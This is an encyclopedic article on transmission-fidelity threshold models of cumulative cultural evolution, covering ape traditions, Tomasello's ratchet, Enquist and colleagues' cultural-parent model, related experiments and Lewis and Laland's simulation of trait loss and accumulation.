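# Transmission-fidelity threshold models of cumulative cultural evolution

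## Cumulative culture and the gap between humans and other apes

In cumulative culture, people keep the changes that others made before them and add further changes. Transmission-fidelity threshold models describe mathematically how this accumulation can begin. Transmission fidelity is how accurately a skill or belief passes from one individual to another. In some of these models, a small gain in fidelity moves a population from a few short-lived traditions to a stock of traditions that keeps growing. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have used the models to study how human abilities came to differ so much from those of other apes.

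Chimpanzees, among our closest living relatives, have their own traditions. Dean, Vale and colleagues (2013), in *Human cumulative culture*, describe how primatologists pooled records from seven long-term field sites and identified 39 behaviour patterns that field workers judged to be cultural, including cracking nuts, inspecting parasites and clasping hands during grooming. Researchers have proposed 24 such traits for orangutans. This evidence is observational. Biologists have moved fish between populations to see whether newcomers pick up the local habits, but they cannot feasibly do the same with apes. Critics doubt that social learning explains every item on the lists.

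Most of the puzzle would remain even without the doubtful items. No chimpanzee technique has a known history like that of even a fairly simple human machine. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which he patented in 1794, built on a long line of Indian machines for a different kind of cotton and on the milling equipment of his day. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, place the start of apparently unlimited growth in human culture within the last few hundred thousand years, or at most the last few million. If culture is so useful, it is odd that only one living species has developed it this far. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, pioneers in the study of cultural evolution, who called the existence of human culture "a deep evolutionary mystery".

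One explanation for the gap is that individual human minds are far more powerful than those of other apes. On this view, technology comes from people's ability to reason about causes, plan ahead and imagine tools that do not exist yet. Some evolutionary psychologists go further and argue that genetically evolved intelligence produces complex behaviour, with culture adding little. The rival explanation is that the difference between individual minds was modest but let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that this accumulated knowledge now accounts for most of the gap.

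In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) quote at length Boyd and Richerson's best-known argument for accumulation, which compares human societies. The !Kung of the Kalahari know which plants they can eat in each season, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit know how to live on Arctic ice, and the Ache how to live in the forests of Paraguay. All three peoples have the same kind of brain. Their knowledge differs because each people inherited a different body of it, which no single person could have worked out alone.

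This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not supply the knowledge, but weaker evidence that human and ape minds differ only a little. A chimpanzee raised in an Inuit camp would not learn to build a kayak, perhaps because it is poor at copying, at understanding, or at both.

The two explanations are hard to separate experimentally. Researchers cannot raise a person without culture to see what that person would invent, and as Mesoudi and Thornton point out, participants arrive at the laboratory with a lot of culturally acquired knowledge and stay for a few hours at most. Reading and writing are cultural inventions that seem to increase intelligence, so individual human intelligence may itself be partly a product of cumulative culture. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, treats the role of causal reasoning as an open question. By copying whoever gets the best results, learners can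 improve a technology they do not understand, but the experiments do not rule out that understanding helps.

People concerned with artificial intelligence took up the question because humans are their main example of one kind of mind gaining vast power over others. They want to know whether a small cognitive change was enough to cause this. If it was, a modest improvement in how AI systems learn, or in how they keep and share what they learn, might also have disproportionately large effects.

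### What counts as cumulative

Social learning is learning by observing or interacting with another individual, or with things that individual has made. A child who learns to knead dough by watching her father is learning socially. A cultural trait is a skill, belief or technique acquired this way, such as the father's bread recipe. An innovation is a new trait or a change to an old one. The father innovates when he first leaves the dough to rise overnight, which improves the bread. The family's baking becomes cumulative when the daughter keeps the overnight rise and starts baking in a closed pot, and her son keeps both changes and uses a different flour.

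Dean and colleagues call the addition of unrelated traits to a repertoire "accumulation" and reserve "cumulative culture" for traits that become more complex or efficient through repeated modification. Borg and colleagues similarly distinguish "wide" traditions from "tall" ones. Chimpanzees fish for termites with blades of grass and scoop algae out of water with branches. Neither technique depends on the other, so together they widen the repertoire without making any tradition taller.

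Researchers disagree about what else the definition of cumulative culture should require. Mesoudi and Thornton propose four core criteria. An individual's behaviour must change; others must acquire the new behaviour by social learning; the behaviour must improve performance; and these steps must repeat, so that one improvement follows another. By performance they mean whatever the learners' tastes and needs favour, such as a shorter route, a sharper blade or a more attractive ornament. They do not require the behaviour to increase the number of surviving children people have, and knowledge of quantum physics, for example, may well not increase it.

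Several well-known cases fail this test. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs that experimenters had introduced, but the tradition did not develop further. Some chimpanzees have switched to a more efficient foraging technique after watching others, which satisfies the first three criteria but not the fourth. When researchers gave chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle with three successive stages and better food at each, the animals did not build on what they had learned to reach the higher stages.

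Homing pigeons, on the other hand, meet all four criteria. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro had one pigeon learn a route home over 12 flights and then fly it 12 times with a naive partner. They then replaced the more experienced bird with another novice, and continued this way across five "generations". These chains ended with shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that flew the same route repeatedly. Mesoudi and Thornton found only one other animal study, on zebra finch song, that met all the criteria.

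The minimal definition of cumulative culture does not require improvement. Buskell and Tennie (2021), in *Mere Recurrence and Cumulative Culture at the Margins*, argue that the usual formulation works for paradigm cases such as recent human toolkits but works badly for marginal ones. Borg and colleagues adopt the minimal definition, which requires only that a population modify socially transmitted traits and retain the modifications. They do so to stay consistent with evolutionary theory, which allows changes to build up when they are neutral or even harmful.

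Buskell and Tennie's minimal definition is looser about results but stricter about mechanism. They tie it to know-how copying, which means acquiring the form of a technique from others rather than being prompted to reinvent it. They acknowledge that this creates a difficulty, which they call "mere recurrence". A behaviour may keep turning up in a population for reasons other than copying.

Which species qualify depends on the definition. Some birdsong changes over time as random drift would predict, with no sign of improvement. It fails Mesoudi and Thornton's test, but would pass the minimal one if young birds copy the altered song and retain the alterations. The pigeons meet the performance criterion, but whether they meet the minimal definition depends on whether one bird copies the other. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that animals might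 instead attend to what others do and then reinvent a similar solution for themselves. Dean and colleagues set a harder test than either, requiring direct evidence that a trait had become more complex and had gone beyond what one individual could invent. According to *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, a paper on Japanese monkeys, no nonhuman species in their review passed.

None of this makes pigeons a rival to humans. Once a flight path is straight there is nothing left to improve. Mesoudi and Thornton therefore list five extended criteria, which they find in human culture and, so far, in no other:

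- traits that depend on earlier traits, as calculus depends on arithmetic;
- branching into separate lineages, such as the bow and the spear-thrower;
- recombination, which means making a new trait by joining existing ones;
- reuse for a new purpose, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges of a kind first made for castle and cathedral doors;
- the creation of new goals, as the car created a demand for better tyres.

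They suspect that these features, more than the core four, underlie human ecological success. If so, cumulative culture in the core sense cannot fully explain what set humans apart. Some researchers have therefore proposed that human culture is special because it is open-ended, with no apparent limit on the new kinds of trait it can produce.

### The ratchet effect

The idea that other apes lack the accurate transmission needed for cumulative culture comes largely from the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello. He and two colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993, and he compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed device that can move forward but not back. In his account, someone invents a primitive version of a tool. A later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps without changing it for many generations, until somebody improves it again.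 Invention moves the ratchet forward, and faithful transmission keeps it from slipping back by preserving each improvement until someone makes the next.

Tomasello claims that humans retain improvements through imitation, teaching and language. Imitation here means copying the steps of a technique as well as aiming for the same result. A person who has seen only a finished bow must work out how to choose and dry the wood, and any improvement in those stages that leaves no visible mark on the bow is likely to be lost. A teacher can show the hidden stages and correct mistakes. Language can convey what is hard to demonstrate, such as where to find water in a drought that comes once in thirty years. Tomasello also stresses conformity, because learners who want to do things the way their group does have a reason to preserve details whose purpose they cannot see.

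Moore and Tennie (2025) argue in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture* that copying underlies language too. The sounds of words are often arbitrary, so a child is unlikely to hit on the local word for water without copying it. If so, every skill that people pass on through speech depends indirectly on copying, even when no one imitates anyone's hand movements. They do not claim that copying is enough, since language learners must also grasp what speakers are trying to do with their words.

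Their letter is a reply to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that others have overstated the role of copying in skilled work and gives more weight to individual learning in an environment that earlier generations have shaped. Experiments give his view some support. Derex reports that people can improve simple tools across generations without copying how their predecessors made them, provided they can tell from the finished tool how to make it. The case for faithful copying is therefore strongest where the form of a trait is arbitrary or where people cannot tell from the product how it was made.

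The ratchet metaphor also misleads in one respect, because a working ratchet does not slip, whereas human populations lose skills, sometimes important ones, while gaining others. Accuracy is also a matter of degree, and Tomasello's verbal account does not establish how accurate transmission must be for gains to exceed losses, or whether a slight increase in accuracy could be enough to change which is larger.

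### What a threshold is

A threshold is a parameter value at which the long-run outcome changes in kind. For an infectious disease, the threshold is an average of one new case per case. Suppose that 100 people are infected and that each case causes, on average, 0.9 new cases before the patient recovers. After ten rounds of transmission about 35 people have the infection, and after fifty rounds the expected number is about half a person, so the outbreak is in practice over. If each case instead causes 1.1 new cases, ten rounds give about 259 cases and fifty give more than 11,700, as long as there are still plenty of people left to infect.

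The same increase of 0.2 matters much less elsewhere on the scale. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 only delays the end of the outbreak, and going from 2.0 to 2.2 speeds up an epidemic that was already under way. This is why thresholds appeal to people who want to explain a large difference between humans and other apes by a small one. The explanation works only if our ancestors were already close to the critical value. A model can show that such a value exists without showing that any real population was near it.

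Individuals who have a skill eventually die, so the skill, like an infection, survives only if enough new individuals acquire it from them. But a threshold in a model of culture could apply to any of three outcomes, and an argument about one does not carry over to the others.

A single trait, such as a way of cracking nuts, may disappear after a few generations or persist indefinitely. This is the closest parallel to the infection.

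A population's repertoire of traditions grows only while it gains traditions faster than it loses them, and growth may stop again at a higher level. A population may be able to sustain each of its traditions and still never have more than a few dozen, because it rarely invents new ones or because it loses old ones as fast as it gains new ones.

Two populations may both be adding traits, one at a slow, steady rate and the other at a rate that rises as its traits accumulate. Mesoudi and Thornton note that models with recombination often produce exponential growth, because each new trait adds material to combine. A large difference in rate can also arise without a threshold, because one population has been slightly faster for a very long time.

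Which of these outcomes separates chimpanzees from humans depends on how chimpanzees maintain their traditions. If they copy techniques from one another, some of their skills are already past the threshold for persistence, and the difference must lie in growth. If each chimpanzee instead works out the technique for itself after a prompt from its companions, as some researchers believe, then copying may never have sustained a chimpanzee technique, and only our ancestors may have crossed the persistence threshold.

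## How learning from several people keeps a skill alive

Whether a single skill lasts is the simplest of these outcomes to model. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) calculated how accurately individuals must learn a skill for it to survive from one generation to the next. The required accuracy depends heavily on how many people each individual learns from.

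Suppose that some adults in a very large population can weave a fish trap, and that each member of the next generation tries to learn the skill from one adult, picked at random. That adult is the learner's cultural parent, whether or not the two are related. Let x be the share of adults who can weave the trap, and p the probability that an attempt to learn from one of them succeeds. Attempts to learn from anyone else always fail. The share of weavers in the next generation, x′, is then

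x′ = px

Nobody learns perfectly, so p is below 1 and the share of people with the skill shrinks every generation. If p is 0.9, the share falls by 10% each generation, just as an outbreak shrinks when each case causes an average of 0.9 new ones.

Repeated attempts to learn from the same parent slow the loss but don't stop it. If p is 0.5 and every learner makes five attempts, 97% of those whose parent can weave will learn. After fifty generations, only about a fifth of the population can still weave. Learners whose parent cannot weave gain nothing from further attempts, so a line of parents and pupils that has lost the skill never regains it.

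### The condition for persistence

Now let each learner make n attempts, each with a different randomly chosen adult. One attempt fails with probability 1 − px, either because the adult cannot weave or because the lesson goes badly. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − px)^n, which gives

x′ = 1 − (1 − px)^n

Whether the skill can survive depends on what happens when it is rare. Suppose one adult in a thousand can weave and each learner approaches two adults. The chance that both can weave is one in a million, which is small enough to ignore, so the learner's chance of success is very nearly the sum of the chances from the two attempts, 2px. With n parents it is about npx, so x′ ≈ npx, and a rare skill spreads only if pn is greater than 1.

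The product pn corresponds to the number of new cases that each case causes in an epidemic. If the population stays the same size and every learner approaches n adults, each adult is approached by n learners on average. An adult who can weave passes the skill to about pn of them.

Growth slows as the skill spreads, because more and more lessons go to people who have already learned from someone else. The share settles where x′ equals x. Enquist and colleagues prove that when pn exceeds 1 there is exactly one such share above zero, and that the population moves towards it from any starting point above zero. With two parents, setting x′ equal to x and solving gives

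x = (2p − 1)/p²

This share is zero when p is 0.5, about 8% at 0.51, 33% at 0.55 and 56% at 0.6. Above the threshold, the skill persists instead of dying out, but the share of people who have it rises continuously from zero, so very few have it just above the threshold.

With ten parents, the skill persists as long as p exceeds 0.1, and Enquist and colleagues calculate that a p of about 0.23 keeps 90% of people skilled. Reaching 90% with two parents would require a p of about 0.76, and with one parent even a p of 0.99 would not be enough.

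Adding parents can therefore have the same effect as better learning. If p is 0.4, two parents make pn 0.8 and the skill dies out, but a third raises pn to 1.2 and about 44% of people keep it. A species could cross this threshold without its members getting better at learning, just because its young began to spend time with more adults. This makes it harder to explain the gap between humans and other apes by cognition alone.

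It is hard to say how many cultural parents animals have. In Simon Reader's survey of primate social learning, 33 of the 46 reports of young animals learning from adults concerned infants and their mothers. But field observers can rarely be sure that the mother was the only source, or even that the infant learned socially. Young marsh tits that appear to learn their song from their fathers may also learn it from their mothers, who sing a virtually identical song while the young are copying. Human crafts said to pass "from father to son" can also have other sources. One study of the Maya found that sons learned hunting from their fathers in 64% of cases, from other relatives in 13% and from people outside the family in 23%.

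### How long a skill lasts in a small group

Even when pn is above 1, a skill can vanish from a group of 100 if enough lessons happen to fail, and given enough time it will. Enquist and colleagues therefore looked at how many generations a skill would be expected to last in groups of 30, 50 and 100, with two cultural parents per learner. As p increases from 0.4 to 0.65, the expected lifetime rises so steeply that they plotted it on a scale from ten generations to a thousand. The rise is steeper in larger groups. They call this a "threshold effect", in which a small increase in p turns short-lived traits into "virtually immortal" ones.

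The two-parent formula helps explain the climb. In a group of 100, about 33 people stay skilled when p is 0.55 and about 56 when p is 0.6. The skill disappears only if chance removes all of them, and their number tends to recover after each bad generation. Losing the skill therefore usually takes several bad generations close together, and long runs of bad luck are much rarer than short ones. In a group of 30, only about 10 and 17 people stay skilled at the same values of p, so the skill is easier to lose.

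The threshold affects how long a skill lasts. It is not strictly a threshold in the long-run outcome, because every skill in a finite group eventually disappears. But at 25 years to a generation, a skill that lasts ten generations survives for 250 years and one that lasts a thousand survives for 25,000, a gap large enough to treat as a difference in outcome for most purposes.

New skills are much more fragile than established ones. In a large population with two parents per learner and a p of 0.6, a lone inventor passes the skill to 1.2 people on average, but has about a 30% chance of passing it to nobody. Including losses in later generations, about 69% of inventions die out before they become established. At a p of 0.55, about 82% do.

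Enquist and colleagues think this explains why useful primate innovations so rarely spread, which had puzzled researchers. They also suggest that chimpanzee groups may have different traditions because different inventions happened to survive in each. Both ideas are plausible, but an invention might also fail because nobody was paying attention, and the model provides no way to distinguish this from bad luck.

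They also use the lifetimes to support Tomasello's idea of the ratchet. A skill that lasts longer has more chances to be improved, so a small gain in accuracy could lead to many more improvements. This makes sense, but skills in this model only spread or vanish and never improve. Lewis and Laland (2012) later simulated how improvements build up in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*.

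### Can one parent ever be enough?

A skill learned from a single parent might survive imperfect learning if, for example, it helped people live longer and so gave them more time to teach it. If p is the chance that a child learns the skill, and having the skill multiplies a person's teaching time by a factor b, the skill persists only if bp is greater than 1. When p is 0.9, the skill must increase teaching time by more than 11% to persist at all, and by 111% to stay with 90% of the population.

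Enquist and colleagues consider benefits of that size extremely unlikely, and they doubt that p often reaches 0.9. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal behaviours, yet its error rate is 15–25% per generation, even with the young learning from several tutors. Their evidence on humans is less direct, because it consists of correlations between learners and the people they learned from, which don't measure how often a lesson succeeds.

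Learners who fail might also work the skill out for themselves. When p is 0.9, about 47% of those who fail would need to do so for 90% of people to have the skill. But then about 47% of people would have it even if nobody learned from anyone. Social learning from one parent therefore cannot explain why a skill that is hard to invent is nearly universal.

The objection is weaker for uncommon skills. If only 1% of people could invent the skill alone, learning from one parent with p = 0.9 would raise the share who have it about ninefold, to 9%. Enquist and colleagues nevertheless conclude that single-parent learning explains little about how common traits are. A skill that people occasionally reinvent also need not disappear permanently.

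But rediscovery does not produce shared customs. If there are six equally good ways to open a nut, people who rediscover one are equally likely to find any of them, and learning from a single parent keeps all six about equally common. Enquist and colleagues simulated this situation for groups of 100 over 300 generations. Most of the increase in how often people shared the same variant came from going from one cultural parent to two. Every learner had ten attempts in both cases, so the gain came from the second parent.

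Copying someone successful is more promising, because successful people are more likely to have useful skills. But learners with many attempts usually do better to spread them across several people. According to Enquist and colleagues, if p is 0.5 and a learner has ten attempts, spending all ten on one successful person is best only if having the skill makes a person more than 512 times as likely to be successful. The threshold is this high because the tenth attempt with the same teacher matters only if the first nine failed, which happens one time in 512.

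With few attempts, learning from one successful person can preserve a skill better than learning from random people. In the paper's example, p is 0.2 and the skill doubles a person's chance of success. Four attempts with one successful person keep the skill alive in about 18% of the population, while four attempts with random people let it die out. By these equations, learning from random people keeps the skill in more of the population only with about eight or more attempts. Enquist and colleagues would not count the advantage of a successful person as a true exception, since a learner has to look at several people to find one.

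### Where the assumptions matter

The model treats a learner's attempts as independent, but somebody with weak hands might fail with every teacher. As an extreme case, suppose 60% of people can learn the trap from anyone who makes it and the other 40% can learn it from nobody. With two parents, the skill still persists, but in 33% of people instead of the 56% that independent attempts would give. The threshold stays the same because, when a skill is rare, hardly any learner has two skilled parents.

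If a learner's two cultural parents always have the same skills, perhaps because one taught the other, learning from the second is no better than trying again with the first, and the skill dies out. A young ape that learns from its mother and grandmother may in effect have little more than one cultural parent.

The model also assumes that nobody forgets the skill. If a fifth of learners forgot it before they could teach it, pn would have to exceed 1.25, which for two parents means a p above 0.625. People can also relearn what they have dropped. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009), in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, argue that a trait's success therefore depends on how well individuals retain it as well as how well it spreads.

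In *Coherence, Muller's Ratchet, and the Maintenance of Culture* (2014), the philosopher Marshall Abrams points out that the single-parent model with a survival benefit is mathematically equivalent to a model of Muller's ratchet, the process by which harmful mutations accumulate in species that reproduce without sex. (Tomasello's ratchet, by contrast, refers to the accumulation of improvements.) Sexual reproduction can counter this process because offspring can get a sound copy of a gene from the other parent, much as a learner can get a skill from a second teacher. Both models assume that what is lost cannot be recovered. This is reasonable for skills that are hard both to learn and to invent, but it poorly describes a choice between two easy alternatives, such as two greetings, where a learner who does not pick up one will pick up the other.

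Abrams also asks why long division survives when many children seem to learn it from a single teacher. He answers that related skills support one another. Suppose a learner acquires each of two related skills from a different person, and someone who has only one of them can work out the other with probability r. Both skills then persist if p(1 + r) is greater than 1. If p is 0.8, r only has to exceed 0.25. If both skills come from the same person, the support only delays their loss.

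On this account, a skill needs more than one route to a learner, and the second need not be another teacher of the same skill. Abrams admits that his evidence about long division is anecdotal.

The least realistic assumption may be that people either have a skill or lack it, since a badly made trap still catches some fish and two poor lessons might add up to a good one. Enquist and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that one can always ask whether an individual has learned to fish for termites. Joseph Henrich's model of population size instead lets skill vary by degree. A learner can also get several kinds of help from one lesson, for instance by watching someone weave a trap and studying the finished product. Acerbi and Tennie (2016), in *The Role of Redundant Information in Cultural Transmission and Cultural Stabilization*, distinguish this from copying the same trait repeatedly.

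### Experiments with one teacher or several

Many experiments on social learning pair one demonstrator with one observer. If the model is right, a chain of such pairs will eventually lose whatever the first demonstrator knew. A tradition that fades in these experiments might therefore have lasted in a group, where each learner can copy several people.

Eriksson and Coultas (2012), in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, passed stories along chains of people to compare learning from two people, or "cultural parents", with learning from one. In some chains, each person received the same story twice from one predecessor and passed it on twice to one successor. In others, each person received a version from each of two predecessors and passed the story on to two successors. Everyone therefore received the story twice, and only the number of sources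 differed. The chains with two parents retained more of the story, both in writing and in speech.

This result supports the main prediction, but not the assumption that attempts are independent. The researchers' estimates suggested that people transmitted the story more accurately the first time than the second. The researchers had already derived a more general model that allows attempts to depend on each other, and it still favoured two parents under conditions they considered plausible.

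Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, gave learners access to either one or five people, called models, from the previous laboratory generation. In the first experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing tool over ten generations, and performance improved only in the groups with five models. In the second, the researchers trained the first generation to tie knots, and skill then declined faster among learners with one model. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five models outperformed those with one.

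The difference may come from participants' ability to choose a good teacher rather than from the mechanism in Enquist and colleagues' model. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, note that participants could see how well each of the five had done. In the image-editing task they tended to copy the best performer, and in the knot task most chose to watch only one person. The other four may thus have served more as alternatives to choose from than as backup.

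Fay and colleagues removed that choice in an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes, either alone or in chains of eight generations. Each person in a chain saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors and had to look at all of them, with the same average time for each. In the chains with one model, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres between the first and last generations. It rose by 0.22 metres with two models and fell by 0.23 metres with four, and neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The larger groups had offered better planes to copy at the start, as well as more variety. Two earlier studies that the paper cites, one on folk tales and one on paper planes, had also found no benefit from larger numbers.

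Participants who saw more planes copied them less closely. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to hold in mind, though participants may also have been combining features from several designs. Either way, the result makes it hard to treat n and p as separate quantities. Doubling the number of cultural parents raises pn only if accuracy falls by less than half.

The result is less informative about whether skills survive. Students already know roughly how to fold a paper plane, so a failed lesson could not remove the skill from the chain, and those who worked alone improved by 1.38 metres without seeing anyone else's design. The story and knot experiments are closer to the model, because the story or skill being passed on could be lost.

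## How a fall in the loss rate starts accumulation

Lewis and Laland tested Enquist and colleagues' argument about longer-lasting skills with a simulation in which traits could change and combine as well as disappear. They tracked a population's whole repertoire, not who knew what, and varied how often it lost traits.

### The simulation

The population can invent only ten traits from scratch, which Enquist and others had earlier named seed traits. It begins with a random two of the ten and then goes through 5,000 events of four kinds:

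- novel invention, with probability r1, adds a seed trait that the population lacks;
- combination, with probability r2, joins two existing traits into a new one;
- modification, with probability r3, adds a new version of an existing trait;
- loss, with probability r4, removes a trait.

The four probabilities sum to 1. People keep the original traits when they modify or combine them, so each of the first three kinds of event adds one trait to the repertoire.

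Suppose the net and the float are seed traits. Making the mesh finer is a modification, and tying floats to the net is a combination. A trait's complexity is the number of seed traits it contains plus the number of modifications, so a fine-meshed net with floats has a complexity of three. Traits that share a seed trait cannot combine, so a net with floats cannot be joined to a basket with floats.

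Each trait also has a utility, a number that measures how useful it is. Seed traits have utilities between 0.75 and 1. A modified trait has the utility of the original plus a random amount, which is as likely to be negative as positive and has a standard deviation of 0.1. A combination has the utility of its better component plus a random amount drawn in the same way. New versions are therefore often worse than old ones.

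The repertoire improves because useful traits tend to survive. When a loss occurs, a trait with a utility of 0.8 is twice as likely to disappear as one with a utility of 1.6. Utility affects which trait is lost, but not how often losses occur. Lewis and Laland defend the link between utility and survival with evidence that people and other animals prefer to copy successful individuals.

Lewis and Laland varied the loss rate from 0.2 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 and kept each of the other rates at 0.1 or higher. They simulated ten populations for every set of rates. They avoided rates of zero so that they could test the effect of modest changes without giving some populations an ability that others lacked entirely.

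To compare how cumulative the cultures were, they recorded the number of traits, their complexity, their utility and the number of lineages, where a lineage is all the traits made from the same seed traits. They averaged these measurements over the last 1,000 events, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captured the differences between populations. This score accounted for 67.3% of the variation. A population with a high score had many traits, complex traits and a high average utility, although its least useful traits tended to be worse than those of other populations.

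Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or less. Above that, populations sometimes had no traits at all. At 0.5 they accumulated a little culture, and as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number, complexity and utility of traits rose sharply. At still lower loss rates, accumulation seemed unavoidable as long as some combination or modification took place.

Lewis and Laland also checked how well each rate predicted the score by itself. Loss explained 75% of the variation, combination 30% and modification about 10%, while novel invention had no significant effect. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rates are not independent. When one rises, at least one other must fall.)

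They concluded that a modest gain in fidelity could be enough to start cumulative culture. They argued that near the persistence threshold, slightly better learning makes traits last much longer, which can bring the loss rate below its critical value. The repertoire then starts to grow. On this account, our ancestors could have begun accumulating culture without acquiring any new kind of mental process.

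### Where the 0.5 comes from

The position of the threshold follows from the rules of the simulation. Three kinds of event add a trait and the fourth removes one, so the expected change per event is

(1 − r4) − r4 = 1 − 2r4

The net change is +0.2 when the loss rate is 0.4, zero when it is 0.5 and −0.2 when it is 0.6. Any simulation with these rules would switch from decline to growth as the loss rate fell below 0.5, whatever the traits were.

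The formula assumes that invention always adds something. Once the population has all ten seed traits, invention can add nothing more, and the repertoire keeps growing only if combination and modification together outpace loss (r2 + r3 > r4). This condition holds whether a failed invention uses up an event or another event takes its place. A loss rate below 0.5 is therefore not enough for lasting growth. The table applies both conditions to the rates that Lewis and Laland used. Its figures are calculated from the model's rules, not taken from their results.

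| Loss rate (r4) | Expected change per event while invention still works | Sets of rates | Sets with r2 + r3 above r4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the ten sets allow lasting growth at a loss rate of 0.4, and nine do at 0.2. This fits the finding that accumulation becomes almost unavoidable as losses get rarer.

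Two examples in the paper, both with a loss rate of 0.4, provide a more direct check. In the first, the rates of invention, combination and modification are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the number of traits levels off. In the second, the rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the number grows exponentially. Lewis and Laland take the contrast as evidence that the type of creativity matters, and the calculation explains why.

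In the first example, combination and modification add 0.3 traits per event and loss removes 0.4. A repertoire that has all its seed traits shrinks until it loses one, which someone can then reinvent. Its size settles where about a third of invention attempts succeed. That would be at roughly 40 traits if all traits were equally likely to disappear, and the paper plots these populations on a scale that ends at 80. In the second example, the repertoire gains an average of 0.1 traits per event even when invention fails, or about 500 over the whole run, and the plot's scale ends at 800.

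The curve is exponential because, for these plots, Lewis and Laland made events more frequent as the number of traits increased, reasoning that a larger repertoire has more traits to lose and to build on. The second population then grows by about 2.5% per unit of time and doubles roughly every 28 units. Its number of traits grows linearly, on average, with the number of events.

The number of possible lineages is also limited. Ten seed traits allow only 1,023, because there are only that many ways to choose one or more of them. Once all of these exist, every new trait is another variant within an existing lineage, so the culture is not open-ended even though the number of traits can rise indefinitely.

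### Less loss or more creativity

A loss rate of 0.5 means that half of all changes to the repertoire are losses, not that a population loses half its traits or that half of all attempts to learn fail. A population that loses four traits a century and gains three has a loss rate of about 0.57. If it starts gaining six a century and still loses four, its loss rate falls to 0.4. In these runs, better retention is therefore indistinguishable from more invention.

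Lewis and Laland anticipated this objection and ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently, with fewer values of each because the calculations took longer. They then used a regression to rank the effects of the rates and the interactions between them. The four strongest effects all involved the loss rate, alone or in an interaction, so Lewis and Laland concluded that the importance of loss was genuine.

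This is good evidence against the idea that loss matters only because the rates have to sum to 1, but weaker evidence against the idea that more creativity would do just as well. Loss and modification interact, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other, as one would expect if growth depends on which is larger. The ranking also depends on how widely the rates vary, and real populations might differ much more in creativity than in how often they lose traits, or the other way round.

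In the independent runs, modification had a larger effect than combination, and the interaction between them had a larger effect than either alone. Lewis and Laland's claim that progress depends more on combination than on modification therefore rests on the first set of runs, where combination had the larger effect. Even in those runs, the most complex traits appeared at intermediate rates of both creative processes, because more of one meant less of the other.

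Modification also protects a lineage by creating spare versions of the same trait. If a population has five kinds of fishing net, losing one does not end its use of nets. In the first set of runs, more modification could increase the number of lineages. More novel invention could reduce it, even though only invention introduces new seed traits, because invention was taking the place of modification.

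Novel invention ranks low largely because of the model's rules. Invention can supply only simple traits from a short list, and Lewis and Laland acknowledge that this excludes inventors who create something complex and highly useful from scratch. They reply that historians of technology have found little evidence of such inventors. Doubling the list to 20 seed traits gave similar results, but a longer list only delays the point at which inventors run out of new ideas.

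### From fidelity to the loss rate

The simulation does not model individuals learning from one another, so Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a proxy for fidelity. They first show mathematically, under assumptions similar to those of Enquist and colleagues, that more accurate learning makes traits disappear less often. They then simulate only the long-term effect on the repertoire. Separating the two timescales keeps the simulation simple, but it also means the 0.5 threshold does not correspond to any particular value of p, the chance that one attempt to learn succeeds.

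An example shows how the missing step might work. Suppose a population has 20 traditions, each lasting ten generations on average, and gains one new tradition per generation. It loses two per generation, so two-thirds of the changes are losses. If slightly better learning makes each tradition last 100 generations on average, the population loses one every five generations. Losses then fall to a sixth of all changes, and the repertoire starts to grow.

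But once it has 100 traditions, it again loses one per generation, and growth stops unless a larger repertoire also yields new traits faster. A fixed r4 hides this because it keeps the ratio of losses to attempted gains the same at every repertoire size. The simulation therefore cannot show that better copying alone leads to endless growth.

Losses also become rarer when people have more cultural parents or live in larger groups. Lewis and Laland regard their results as support for the idea that large populations help knowledge accumulate, but their simulation leaves out population size, so it cannot show how much of a fall in losses is due to fidelity. Losses also depend on how difficult a skill is. Andersson and Törnberg's *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* calculates an example in which a population of 50 can only just sustain a skill of a certain complexity. The skill deteriorates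 if it becomes more complex or the population shrinks, even if nothing else changes.

Fidelity can also affect the gains, because an invention adds little to a culture if it is lost when its inventor dies. Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, in *From cultural traditions to cumulative culture*, calculate that when each newcomer learns from one other individual with accuracy a, an invention spreads beyond its inventor with probability a/(1 + a). This probability is 33% when a is 0.5 and 47% when a is 0.9. Better learning would raise the rate of lasting innovation as well as lower the rate of loss, so a proxy based on loss alone would understate the importance of fidelity. However, some modifications may begin as copying errors, in which case more accurate copying would also remove a source of new traits.

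### Models that vary accuracy directly

Kempe and colleagues also simulated individuals who learn a single trait with an unlimited number of levels, each an improvement on the one before. Each newcomer tries to learn from n others. Newcomers must learn the levels in order, and they succeed at each with probability a. A newcomer starting from nothing would learn the tenth level from a single expert 35% of the time if a is 0.9, but only 11% if a is 0.8. After learning from others, the newcomer has a fixed chance of adding one level.

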